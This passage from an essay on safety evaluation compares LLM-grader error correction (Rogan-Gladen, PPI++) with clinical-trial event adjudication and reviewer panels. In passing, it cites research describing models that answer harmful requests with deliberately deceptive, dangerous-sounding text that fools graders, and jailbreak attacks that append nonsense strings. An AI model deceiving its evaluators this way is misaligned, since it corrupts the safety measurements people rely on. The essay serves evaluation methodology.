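The same holds in trials. In an example from Kahan and colleagues, a treatment truly changes the event rate by 20 percentage points. The measured change will average 18 points if both error rates are 5%, and 14 points if both are 15%. When the treatment does nothing, equal error rates do not create an effect. Kahan and colleagues assume equal error rates in both arms because assessors who don't know the treatment have little reason to err more in one arm. This is one reason trial results often hold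 up despite a good deal of misclassification.

If a grader shifts both models' scores by the same constant, the bias cancels when the models are compared, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out. With safe/unsafe labels, shared bias cancels only partly, because a grader with the same error rates on both models makes different numbers of errors on each if their failure rates differ.

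The invented grader's errors shrink the relative difference between two models more than the absolute one. If model A fails on 10% of prompts and an improved version fails on 5%, the grader reports 12.5% and 8.75%, so a halving looks like a 30% reduction. False alarms cause the relative shrinkage. A grader with perfect specificity and 80% sensitivity would report 8% and 4%, which is still a halving. The invented grader also shrinks the absolute difference from 5 to 3.75 percentage points, which makes it harder to detect. By the standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions, the evaluators would need about 2.4 times as many prompts per model as with a perfect grader.

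### Unequal errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose model B truly fails on 12% of prompts, which makes it slightly less safe than model A. It tends to embed harmful content in stories, and the grader catches only half of its unsafe outputs. The grader's specificity is 95% for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Unsafe outputs caught | 8.0% | 6.0% |
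| False alarms | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Reported rate | 12.5% | 10.4% |

The evaluation ranks B as the safer model by 2.1 points, but B is less safe by 2 points. Using more prompts would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong ranking.

The reported difference is the sum of two parts. The true difference of 2 points, multiplied by model A's J of 0.75, contributes +1.5 points. The drop of 30 points in sensitivity, applied to the 12% of B's outputs that are unsafe, contributes −3.6. In general, the second part is

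true rate of B × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate of B) × change in specificity

Because most outputs are safe, a small change in specificity can affect this expression more than a large change in sensitivity. In this example, B's sensitivity has to fall from 80% to below 67.5% to reverse the ranking, but if it stayed at 80%, a rise in specificity from 95% to just above 96.7% would be enough. A validation study with a few hundred labels could easily miss a difference of that size.

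A grader that is equally accurate on two models can still create a false difference between their reported results. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the grader has 76% sensitivity and 84% specificity on the first system, and 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity on the second.

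They also collect signs that this happens in practice. In an earlier jailbreaking paper, Maksym Andriushchenko and co-authors noted that two different graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, a mistake that was rare with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader put it at 64% and 36%. At least one of the two graders must have ranked the models wrongly or applied a different definition of success. Comparisons between attacks have the same weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that add strings of nonsense to a prompt may produce confused replies that graders flag even though they contain nothing usable.

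### Working back to the true rate

If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can solve the first formula for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It subtracts the rate the grader would report for a perfectly safe model, then divides by J to undo the shrinkage. For model A this gives (12.5% − 5%) / 0.75 = 10%. For model B, where the grader's sensitivity is 50%, J is 0.45 and the result is (10.4% − 5%) / 0.45 = 12%, which restores the correct ranking.

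Lee and colleagues write the same formula in terms of accuracy. Model A's reported accuracy of 87.5% corrects to (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 90%, again a failure rate of 10%. The precision correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety* leaves out failures the grader missed. Dividing by sensitivity accounts for them and also gives a failure rate of 10% (12.5% × 0.64 / 0.80).

All of these corrections inherit any consistent mistakes in the human labels.

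The correction also adds uncertainty, because evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a limited calibration set. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance. With t for the true rate, r for the reported rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of graded outputs, and u and s for the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the calibration set, it is

variance ≈ [ r(1 − r)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/u + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s ] / J²

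The division by J² is the main problem. When J falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the same uncertainty in the numerator produces an interval three times as wide. Lee and colleagues corrected the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human votes between pairs of model answers, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 95% intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

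The formula can also help evaluators decide how many safe and unsafe outputs to label. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which can be estimated only from safe outputs. Evaluators often fill a calibration set with unsafe outputs instead, because those are scarce. For the invented grader, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule would split a set of 200 into about 44 unsafe and 156 safe outputs. Evaluators can follow the rule only roughly, because nobody knows which outputs are unsafe until someone has labelled them.

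### Combining human labels with the grader

If people label a random sample of a model's outputs, the sample already gives an unbiased estimate of that model's failure rate with no grader at all. Rogan-Gladen uses those labels only to estimate error rates and ignores how many of the sampled outputs were unsafe. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human estimate instead and uses the grader to reduce its sampling error. In the version that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed, the estimate of a rate is

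estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other outputs − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose people label a random sample of 200 of model A's outputs and find 22 unsafe (11%). The grader flags 27 of the same 200 (13.5%) but only 12.5% of 1,000 other outputs. The labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly more unsafe outputs than usual, so the estimate should be lower than 11%. Weighting the difference between the grader's two rates by λ = 0.5 gives 11% + 0.5 × (12.5% − 13.5%) = 10.5%.

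The weight λ determines how far the grader's labels move the estimate. Its best value is the covariance between the human and grader labels, divided by the variance of the grader's labels and by one plus the ratio of labelled to unlabelled outputs. For the invented grader with these sample sizes, it is about 0.51. If the grader's labels are unrelated to the human ones, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one based on human labels alone.

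The table shows each method's typical (root-mean-square) error for model A, in percentage points, calculated from these variance formulas. The calculations assume that the grader labels 1,000 outputs and people label a separate random sample.

| Method | 100 human labels | 200 human labels | 400 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grader | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
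| Human labels alone | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| PPI++ | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

With 100 labels, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is typically further from the truth than the uncorrected rate. With 200, it is typically about as far off, although its interval does reflect the uncertainty. In every column, ignoring the grader and reporting the human rate would be better than using Rogan-Gladen.

The same happens with real graders. On Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone gave a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for all seven current graders they tested. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, one of the four graders they tested (GPT-4.1-mini) was accurate enough for the correction to give the lower variance over part of the range of true rates.

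A weak grader adds little to PPI++ either. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), the graders explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings. That limits the reduction in standard error to about 4%, and the observed gains were no larger. The invented grader explains about 46% of the variation in human labels and could cut the standard error by up to 27%.

### Why each model needs its own labels

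PPI++ needs the labelled outputs to be a random sample from the model being measured. If evaluators choose them in some other way, the human rate is wrong, and the grader term does not correct it. For example, if half of the calibration set is unsafe, as in the style experiment of Eiras and colleagues, the human rate is 50%, and the invented grader flags 42.5% of the set. With λ = 0.5, the estimate for model A becomes 50% + 0.5 × (12.5% − 42.5%) = 35%, although the true rate is 10%. Rogan-Gladen still works with this set because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

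Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines reusing one calibration set for every model, which would save a great deal of labelling. Suppose the labels come from model A and the evaluators want model B's failure rate. PPI++ would start from A's human-labelled failure rate and add λ times the difference between the two models' reported rates. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, that difference is J times the true difference, so the estimate is right on average only if λ = 1/J. Fiedler shows that with this value PPI++ becomes the Rogan-Gladen estimator. The weight λ for the invented grader rises from about 0.5 to 1.33, and for a poor grader with a J of 0.2 it would be 5.

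The same multiplier applies to any mismatch in error rates. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that correcting a new version of an AI agent with the old version's error rates removes the shrinkage but divides the part of the difference due to unequal errors by the old J. In the earlier example, applying model A's error rates to model B gives B a corrected rate of (10.4% − 5%) / 0.75 = 7.2%. B now looks 2.8 points safer than A, compared with 2.1 before the correction.

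### A shared correction with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested this with simulations and real data. In the simulations, two models differed in accuracy by 5 points, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity were equal. With a J of 0.3 for both models, the uncorrected difference was far too small, as the shrinkage formula predicts (0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points). Fiedler then made the second model progressively easier to grade while still applying the same correction to both models. When the second model's J reached 0.6, the shared correction had a larger bias than no correction, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed fairly stable throughout.

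The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. It does not measure safety, but its answer key supplies undisputed true labels. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 717 biology questions. The grader, Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration.

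The grader's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. Much of the gap came from false alarms, since the grader rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 2.5% of Qwen's. The table converts Fiedler's accuracies into failure rates.

| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
| Uncorrected | 33.3% | 21.8% | +11.5 (6.3 to 16.5) |
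| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 58.3% | 36.6% | +21.8 (11.7 to 34.1) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 43.0% | 36.6% | +6.6 (−34.6 to 64.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 19.5% | 33.1% | −13.7 (−22.4 to −4.2) |

Gemma 3 actually failed less often, but the uncorrected rates ranked the models in the wrong order. The shared correction nearly doubled the false difference, with an interval well clear of zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. A second grader, Mistral Large, produced the same pattern.

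Only PPI++ got the direction of the gap right, and it used no more human labels in total than the shared correction. But it overstated the gap almost threefold. With twice as many labels, the estimate was −13.3 points, and the interval excluded the true value. Fiedler takes this as a warning against trusting any method when the grader is this poor. A low J alone should make PPI++ imprecise but not biased, so some of the error probably comes from which questions happened to be in the calibration third.

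### When correcting is worse than not correcting

A shared Rogan-Gladen correction divides the reported difference in a comparison by J, which enlarges the difference without changing its sign. The correction therefore helps only if the true difference is closer to the enlarged figure than to the original. It always increases the error if the reported ranking is wrong, and it also does harm if the reported difference is already about right or too large.

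Two other MMLU-Pro subjects show how easily this happens. On mathematics, Gemma 3 was ahead of the other model by only 0.3 points. The Gemma 4 grader had a similar J for both models (0.64 and 0.67), but the uncorrected rates put Gemma 3 behind by 3.8 points, and the shared correction widened this to 5.7. On law, Mistral Large's grades gave failure rates of 28% and 30% when the true rates were 67% and 69%. Both rates were 39 points too low, so the difference between them was almost exactly right, but the shared correction increased it from 2.5 points to 12.6.

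Noise can distort a reported result as much as bias can. Lee and colleagues ranked six Chatbot Arena models across 100 random splits of the data and counted how often the ranking matched the one from human votes.

| Grader | Share of votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
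| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Correction helped a lot when the raw ranking was nearly always wrong. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was usually right, and a correction based on few labels mostly added noise to it. With four times as many calibration labels, the correction helped there too. (The uncorrected figure dropped because fewer votes were left for testing.)

Very small calibration sets can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied Rogan-Gladen to systems that sometimes recommend titles missing from a catalogue. For one film catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. This happens whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. Many implementations, including Lee and colleagues' published code, replace negative results with zero, so a reader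 could mistake a failed correction for a perfectly safe model. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) is more cautious, keeping the raw figures as its main results and using the corrected ones to show where the calibration fails.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish J for each model and the gap between the two values, both with confidence intervals, before they rely on a shared correction. The mathematics result shows that a small gap is not enough to justify one, and Chouldechova and colleagues' example shows this even more clearly. The grader's J is 0.6 for both systems, so the gap is zero, but a shared correction would increase the false difference from 14 points to 23. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Chouldechova and colleagues advise reporting a grader's performance for each target system and, where relevant, each attack.

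Estimating a grader's sensitivity takes many labels when failures are rare. If the sensitivity is about 80%, estimating it to within 10 points requires roughly 60 unsafe outputs from each model. To find that many in a simple random sample, evaluators would have to label about 600 outputs if the model fails 10% of the time, and about 6,000 if it fails 1% of the time.

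## Event definitions, reviewer panels and disagreements

Every correction in the previous section assumes the human label is correct. But people produce that label by applying a definition to whatever evidence they have, and when two of them disagree, someone has to settle it. In a trial, before the committee reads its first case, the charter specifies the event definitions, the evidence reviewers will use and how disagreements will be settled.

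### What a charter fixes

The *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, the review of blocked arteries in leukaemia patients, prints its charter's definitions in full. A hospital stay counts as a heart failure event only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Heart failure was the main reason for admission, and the stay lasted at least 24 hours.
- The patient had at least one new or worsening symptom, such as breathlessness.
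- Doctors found at least two physical signs, such as swollen ankles or crackling sounds in the lungs, or one such sign plus one test result, such as an X-ray showing congested lungs.
- Doctors started or stepped up treatment for heart failure.

Suppose a patient arrives at hospital breathless, has an X-ray showing lung congestion and a blood test typical of heart failure, and goes home two days later after receiving intravenous drugs to remove fluid. Most cardiologists would probably call this heart failure. But if nobody filed the physical examination notes, the record contains no physical signs and the case fails the third condition. Unless the charter makes an exception for missing documents, the committee has to rule that there was no event.

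PACE's charter includes such exceptions for some events. A stroke normally needs confirmation from a specialist, a brain scan or a lumbar puncture. If the file has none of these, the full committee meets to review the case and may accept it on the symptoms alone, but only by consensus. An unwitnessed death with no known cause counts as sudden cardiac death if someone saw the patient alive and stable in the previous 24 hours. Otherwise the cause is "undetermined", a label that reviewers should use sparingly under the charter.

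| What a charter fixes | PACE | Equivalent for chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A list of conditions for each type of event | What a reply must contain to count as unsafe |
| Evidence | Everything in the trial database | The request, the reply, earlier turns, tool logs |
| Missing evidence | For strokes, a full meeting and consensus | A verdict for cut-off, blocked or unreadable replies |
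| Votes | Two reviewers working separately | The number of labellers or graders |
| Disagreements | A third reviewer, then a meeting | A tie-break rule and someone to apply it |

Under PACE's definitions, the review reduced the number of patients with a recorded arterial event from 111 of 449 (25%) to 78 (17%). Angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) was recorded in 28 patients before the review and in none after it. The committee rejected mild symptoms that had not led to a hospital stay or a change in medication, unless the record named a specific diseased artery. It had no hospital records beyond the trial database, so it couldn't check whether an event recorded as "chest pain" had been something more serious.

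The trial's sponsor commissioned this review after the drug's side effects had become a concern, and the paper concludes that the earlier figure was probably too high. That may be right, but a stricter definition of a side effect tends to make a drug look safer, and a stricter definition of "unsafe output" does the same for a model. A strict definition deserves more suspicion when the party that benefits from a low count chose it.

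### PARAGON-HF under looser criteria

Strict criteria put the sponsor at a disadvantage in the PARAGON-HF trial. The trial compared the drug combination sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 heart failure patients whose hearts still pumped with near-normal strength. The main outcome was the total number of heart failure hospitalisations and cardiovascular deaths.

FDA (2020), a briefing document for the agency's outside advisers, gives the result under both sets of verdicts. By the committee's verdicts, the event rate on sacubitril/valsartan was 0.87 times the rate on valsartan alone (95% interval 0.75 to 1.01, P = 0.06), so the trial narrowly missed its target. By the investigators' verdicts, the ratio was 0.84 (0.74 to 0.97, P = 0.01). According to MDedge's *FDA panel supports expanded HF role for sacubitril/valsartan*, the investigators counted 226 more heart failure hospitalisations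 than the committee did on the combination and 290 more on valsartan. They counted 56 fewer cardiovascular deaths on the combination and 58 fewer on valsartan.

Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) report in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* that the committee confirmed only 69% of the heart failure hospitalisations in PARAGON-HF, and that nearly 92% of the rejections were due to inadequate documents. Of the patients whose first reported hospitalisation the committee confirmed, 27.9% later died, compared with 26.5% of those whose hospitalisation it rejected and 10.7% of those with none. This suggests that many of the rejected events were real, although patients with heart failure who enter hospital for any reason are more likely to die. Wandel and several co-authors work for Novartis, which ran the trial and makes the drug it tested.

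If a committee wrongly rejects real events at the same rate in both arms, the ratio between the arms stays the same, but there are fewer events and the confidence interval is wider. FDA staff gave this explanation for the PARAGON-HF results, calling the two ratios "virtually identical". It appears to be only part of the explanation. Estimated from the published intervals, the P value would have fallen to about 0.04 if only the interval had narrowed, and to about 0.02 if only the ratio had dropped. Chance could easily have produced such a small drop in the ratio.

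In a 2021 paper, G. Michael Felker and co-authors had experts judge the heart failure hospitalisations again under looser, probabilistic criteria. Wandel and colleagues report that this also made the result nominally positive, and that the looser criteria would accept a large share of the rejected events.

FDA staff had a similar idea, which they called "partial credit". If a committee thinks each of 100 files like the one with the missing notes is 70% likely to describe a real event, a yes/no rule counts either none or all of them, while partial credit counts 70. This uses more of the information in doubtful cases, but the total is right only if about 70% of the events that reviewers rate at 70% are real, which is hard to check without better evidence than the reviewers had.

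Another problem is that people who loosen the criteria after seeing a trial's results may do so because of those results. At the advisers' meeting, the consumer representative Cynthia Chauhan asked whether reopening PARAGON-HF would encourage companies to rescue other failed trials. MDedge reports that another adviser, Dr Nissen, called the concern valid and said such re-analysis should be rare and conservative. The advisers voted 12 to 1 that the data supported using the drug in these patients (Novartis, 2020). They also had other evidence, including an earlier trial in patients with weaker hearts, so the vote was not a judgment on the looser criteria alone.

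Reviewing a trial's events again does not always change its result. In *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, a second committee reviewed 998 possible heart failure hospitalisations from a trial of a diabetes drug. It agreed with the first committee on 825 (82.7%, a kappa of 0.60), rejected 102 events the first had accepted, and accepted 71 the first had rejected. These changes mostly cancelled out, reducing the total from 692 events to 661, and the comparison between drug and placebo barely changed. In PARAGON-HF, by contrast, the looser criteria mainly added events, and the original result was already close to the threshold for statistical significance.

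### Willingness to comply and usefulness to an attacker

People writing a safety rubric also have to decide what counts as harm. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored the model's willingness to comply, not whether the model's instructions would work. They counted a reply as harmful if it gave some relevant information, even under heavy caveats, but not if it seemed to engage while steering away from the request.

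A rubric could instead define the event as a reply that would help someone do harm. The two definitions can give very different counts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Mei et al. and Yan et al., who found that a large share of apparently successful attacks had produced invented or practically useless instructions. It also cites Panfilov et al., who describe models that answer harmful requests with deliberately deceptive text that sounds dangerous and fools graders.

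Willingness is easier to label, because a reader doesn't need to know chemistry to see that a model has agreed to write a recipe. It is probably also the better measure of a model's safeguards, since a more capable model that is equally willing might write a recipe that works. Usefulness is closer to the harm people worry about, but labelling it takes experts and sometimes a practical test. It also mixes safety with competence, so a weak model can score well because its instructions are bad. An evaluator making claims about real-world risk needs usefulness labels, because willingness labels cannot validate a grader for that purpose.

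### When the grader missed "safe help"

Finer categories create more boundaries on which reviewers can disagree. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested how a developer's standing instructions change the behaviour of 13 models. The grader, a small language model called Llama 3.1 8B, sorted about 2.4 million replies into six categories, including "safe help" for replies that limit harmful assistance and offer a safe alternative. One person then labelled 105 of the replies without seeing the grader's labels.

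| Person's label | Replies | Same label from grader |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 (92%) |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Clarifying question | 15 | 14 (93%) |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 (19%) |
| Treating quoted text as data, not instructions | 4 | 0 |

Overall agreement was 68.6%, with a kappa of 0.56, and safe help accounted for 22 of the 33 disagreements. The grader had labelled 15 of those 22 replies as compliance, six as refusals and one as a clarifying question.

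Gupta and Tanwisuth, with help from an AI system, checked the 22 disputed replies against the rubric. The person's label fit the rubric in 12 cases. In seven others, the reply gave information without declining or limiting anything, which on its own does not meet the definition of safe help. The remaining three depended on the user's request, which neither the person nor the grader had seen. If those seven replies were really compliance, the grader found 5 of 20 safe-help replies instead of 5 of 27. That is still poor, though the evidence comes from one rater and one small grader.

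Whether these errors matter depends on what the evaluators count. Gupta and Tanwisuth's main analysis separates refusals from everything else, so 16 of the 22 errors do not affect it. If an evaluation instead counts compliance with harmful requests as the event, a grader that mistakes safe help for compliance would raise false alarms, much like the grader that Lin and colleagues used.

The study's rubric was also inconsistent. The grader judged each reply three times, using three wordings of the instructions that were supposed to be equivalent. One wording had a different rule for replies that refuse and then comply, such as the hospital-password email, so some of the disagreement between the three runs may have come from the instructions. A charter would have one rule for mixed replies, for example that the most harmful part decides the label.

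### Replies that nobody can grade

Labellers can't judge some replies confidently. A reply may stop at a length limit just before the harmful part, the model provider's filter may block it, or it may contain technical claims that the labeller can't assess. Gupta and Tanwisuth excluded empty, blocked replies from their scoring. About 11,000 of their 2.4 million replies received an invalid label, but these were under half a percent of the total and probably made little difference.

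When nobody can grade many of the replies, the way those replies are counted can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts. Model A gives 100 unsafe replies and 40 that nobody can grade, while model B gives 110 unsafe replies and 5 that nobody can grade. Model A looks safer if the ungradable replies are excluded, but model B looks safer if they count as unsafe, because the totals are then 140 for A and 115 for B.

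| Treatment of ungradable replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Leave out | 10.4% | 11.1% |
| Count as unsafe | 14.0% | 11.5% |

Model A looks safer under the first two rules and less safe under the third. A committee that rejects every undocumented event in effect applies the first rule, which favours the developer in a safety evaluation. Evaluators should choose a rule before they see the results, and publish the number of ungradable replies for each model so that readers can calculate both extremes.

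Separating the causes also helps. Evaluators can rerun a truncated reply with a higher length limit and send a technical one to an expert. A blocked reply counts as a safe outcome if the evaluation covers the whole product, including the filter, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the filter.

A reply can also be readable and still have more than one defensible label, like the 98 disputed heart attacks in PURSUIT that would have divided clinicians. Recording only a single verdict hides the disagreement. Evaluators could instead keep the votes and count a reply that two of three labellers call unsafe as two-thirds of an event. The fraction shows how divided labellers are under the rubric, and many split votes are a reason to rewrite the rubric.

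### Two readers and a third when they disagree

For possible blocked arteries and heart failure, the PACE committee settled disagreements in steps:

1. Two members read the file separately and voted.
2. If they disagreed, a third member, a cardiologist, voted.
3. If the three votes still did not settle the case, the panel met to discuss it.

When reviewers disagreed about a stroke, a vein clot or diseased leg arteries, the case skipped the third vote and went straight to a meeting with the relevant specialist. The committee had five members, including one neurologist and one specialist in vascular medicine, so a majority could easily have outvoted the only expert on a question. The members decided all cases involving a death by consensus.

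Three votes on a yes/no question always produce a majority, so the third step was presumably for cases where the reviewers chose three different types of event.

Using a third reader only for disagreements gives the same verdicts as having three people read every case, provided the third reader judges the case separately. It also requires fewer readings. If each reader wrongly accepts 10% of non-events, and their errors are unrelated, the first two will disagree on 18% of non-events, so the panel needs an average of 2.18 readings per non-event instead of 3.

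Other trials gave more weight to particular people. In the heart failure trials that Wandel and colleagues studied, disagreements went straight to a committee discussion, and the chair broke ties. In PURSUIT, senior cardiologists resolved disagreements. This makes sense if the chair or the senior group is more accurate, but one person's habits can then determine the outcome of many borderline cases.

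If the first two readers make the same mistake, none of these procedures catches it, because the case is closed once they agree. PURSUIT's senior group therefore reread a tenth of the cases on which the first two readers had agreed. A team that uses two automated graders and calls in a person only when the graders disagree needs a similar check.

### How much a larger panel helps

The benefit of a panel depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Kahan and colleagues consider three reviewers who each wrongly accept 10% of non-events, independently of one another. A majority vote wrongly accepts a non-event only if at least two of them do. The chance of exactly two errors is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and of three errors 0.1%, so the panel's false-positive rate is 2.8%. If the three always vote alike, the rate stays at 10%, the same as for one reviewer.

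Most real panels will fall in between. The table shows the false-positive rate for other correlations between the reviewers' errors, calculated with the beta-binomial model that Kahan and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Correlation between errors | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
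| 0.5 | 10% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A modest correlation removes much of the benefit. At 0.25, five reviewers do worse than three would with a correlation of 0.1.

Kahan and colleagues also simulated how this affects a trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Each simulated trial had 1,000 patients, and the treatment cut the event rate from 50% to 41.2%. Power would have been 80% with perfect verdicts, but it was about 40% with one reviewer who misjudged 20% of events and 20% of non-events. Adding two reviewers raised it from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation was 0.1, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when the correlation was 0.9. Even at the lower correlation, going from five reviewers to seven added only 3.7 percentage points.

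The gain comes from a higher Youden's J. One reviewer with error rates of 20% has a J of 0.6, while three such reviewers with unrelated errors have a combined J of 0.79, so the measured difference between the arms shrinks less. For the same reason, AI evaluators who use a panel to label outputs will usually need fewer prompts to tell two models apart.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that trials will rarely benefit much from more than three reviewers, because published correlations between reviewers tend to be above 0.5. This step looks weaker than the rest of their argument. The correlation in their simulation seems to describe how often reviewers make the same mistake on cases with the same true answer, but published figures are usually kappas across all cases, which also count agreement when both reviewers are right. If half of all cases are true events and two reviewers each err on a random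 10% of cases, their kappa will be 0.64 even if their errors are unrelated. A third reviewer could therefore still help a lot when kappa is high.

Measuring shared errors requires knowing the right answers. Clinical trialists seldom know them, but AI evaluators can compare several graders with the reference labels in a calibration set and count how often the graders are wrong on the same items.

When nobody knows whether site doctors or central experts are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues suggest a panel of one site doctor and two central experts. If their errors are unrelated, and the site doctor wrongly accepts 20% of non-events while each expert wrongly accepts 10%, their formula gives the mixed panel a false-positive rate of 4.6%, compared with 2.8% for three experts. If the error rates are swapped, the mixed panel's rate is 7.2% and the three experts' is 10.4%. The mixed panel is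 never far from the best choice in these examples. An AI evaluation could guard against the same uncertainty by giving the grader one vote alongside two people, at least on the sample that people label.

### Voting alone or discussing the case

Discussion can correct errors that voting can't. One reviewer may have noticed a test result that the others missed, or may know that a chemical in a chatbot's recipe doesn't exist. Discussion can also reveal that two reviewers are reading the same rule differently, so that the charter can be clarified.

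The main argument against discussion is that it makes reviewers' errors more alike. Kahan and colleagues describe a group that follows one dominant member and so is effectively a single reviewer, possibly a bad one. In their simulations, group discussion helped when it clearly reduced reviewers' individual errors, but a large rise in the correlation between their errors could outweigh a small reduction.

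A meeting is worth holding only if discussion noticeably improves reviewers' judgement, because it can also make their errors more correlated. For example, if three reviewers each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their majority vote is wrong 18.4% of the time. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.9 and cuts each reviewer's error rate to 19%, the panel's error rate rises to about 19%. If it raises the correlation by the same amount but cuts each reviewer's rate to 18%, the panel's rate falls to about 18%.

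PACE's procedure is a sensible compromise because members voted alone first and met only to discuss the cases that needed it. The separate votes also leave a record of how often reviewers disagreed, which a committee that discusses every case from the start would not have. Kahan and colleagues also recommend that reviewers judge test cases before the trial begins and receive more training if they fall short of an agreed standard.

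### Panels of language models

Many teams hope to get the benefits of a panel by combining several automated graders. This costs far less than hiring more people, but language models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives strong evidence that graders make the same mistakes. On several of the harmful requests, its four graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. The researchers then tested whether a grader would also misjudge replies that other graders had misjudged. Three of the graders were right on 51% to 59% of all replies in the balanced sample, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other graders got wrong. If the graders' errors had been unrelated to one another and to the type of reply, their accuracy would not have dropped.

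One possible explanation is that the graders shared a general lean towards "harmful" rather than misreading the same sentences. Suppose each grader flags 90% of harmful replies and 82% of harmless ones, and their errors are otherwise unrelated. Each would be right 54% of the time on a balanced sample. Nearly all the replies that the other three got wrong would be harmless, and a grader would be right on only 18% of these, much like the real graders. A majority vote would not correct shared misreadings, and it would make a shared lean worse, because three graders that each flag 82% of harmless replies flag about 91% of them by majority.

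The sample probably strengthened the pattern because it included only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. This means at least one language model had already misjudged each harmless reply. Graders may share fewer errors on ordinary output.

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from medicine in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* They used Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 as a jury to score diagnoses for patients in South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists had made their own diagnoses and used them to score 330 others, most of which came from AI models. The three models received the specialists' diagnoses and reasoning and scored the same 330, and the jury's score was the average of theirs.

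The jury ranked the diagnoses in much the same order as the specialists but gave lower scores. Its ranking agreed with the original panels' ranking more closely than a second set of human panels did, although the second set scored only 30 diagnoses and not all the differences were statistically significant. After Rouillard and colleagues adjusted the jury's scores to match the specialists' scale, the jury did as well as the second human panels or better on every measure.

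They also counted severe errors, where a reviewer rated a diagnosis as much safer than the original panel, which had judged it dangerous. The jury made such errors on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the second human panels on 16.7%. The human figure is probably two errors in twelve cases, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Even here, the jurors' errors overlapped. At least one juror made a severe error in eight cases, and in five of those at least two jurors did. If the jurors had erred independently at the same individual rates, fewer than one case with two or more severe errors would be expected. The jury did slightly worse on this measure than o3 alone, which had an error rate of 3.2%. Some of these errors may not have been the jurors' fault. In one case the specialists had penalised a diagnosis for omitting tuberculosis although it was listed, and in another they knew the patient's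 age, which the jury did not have.

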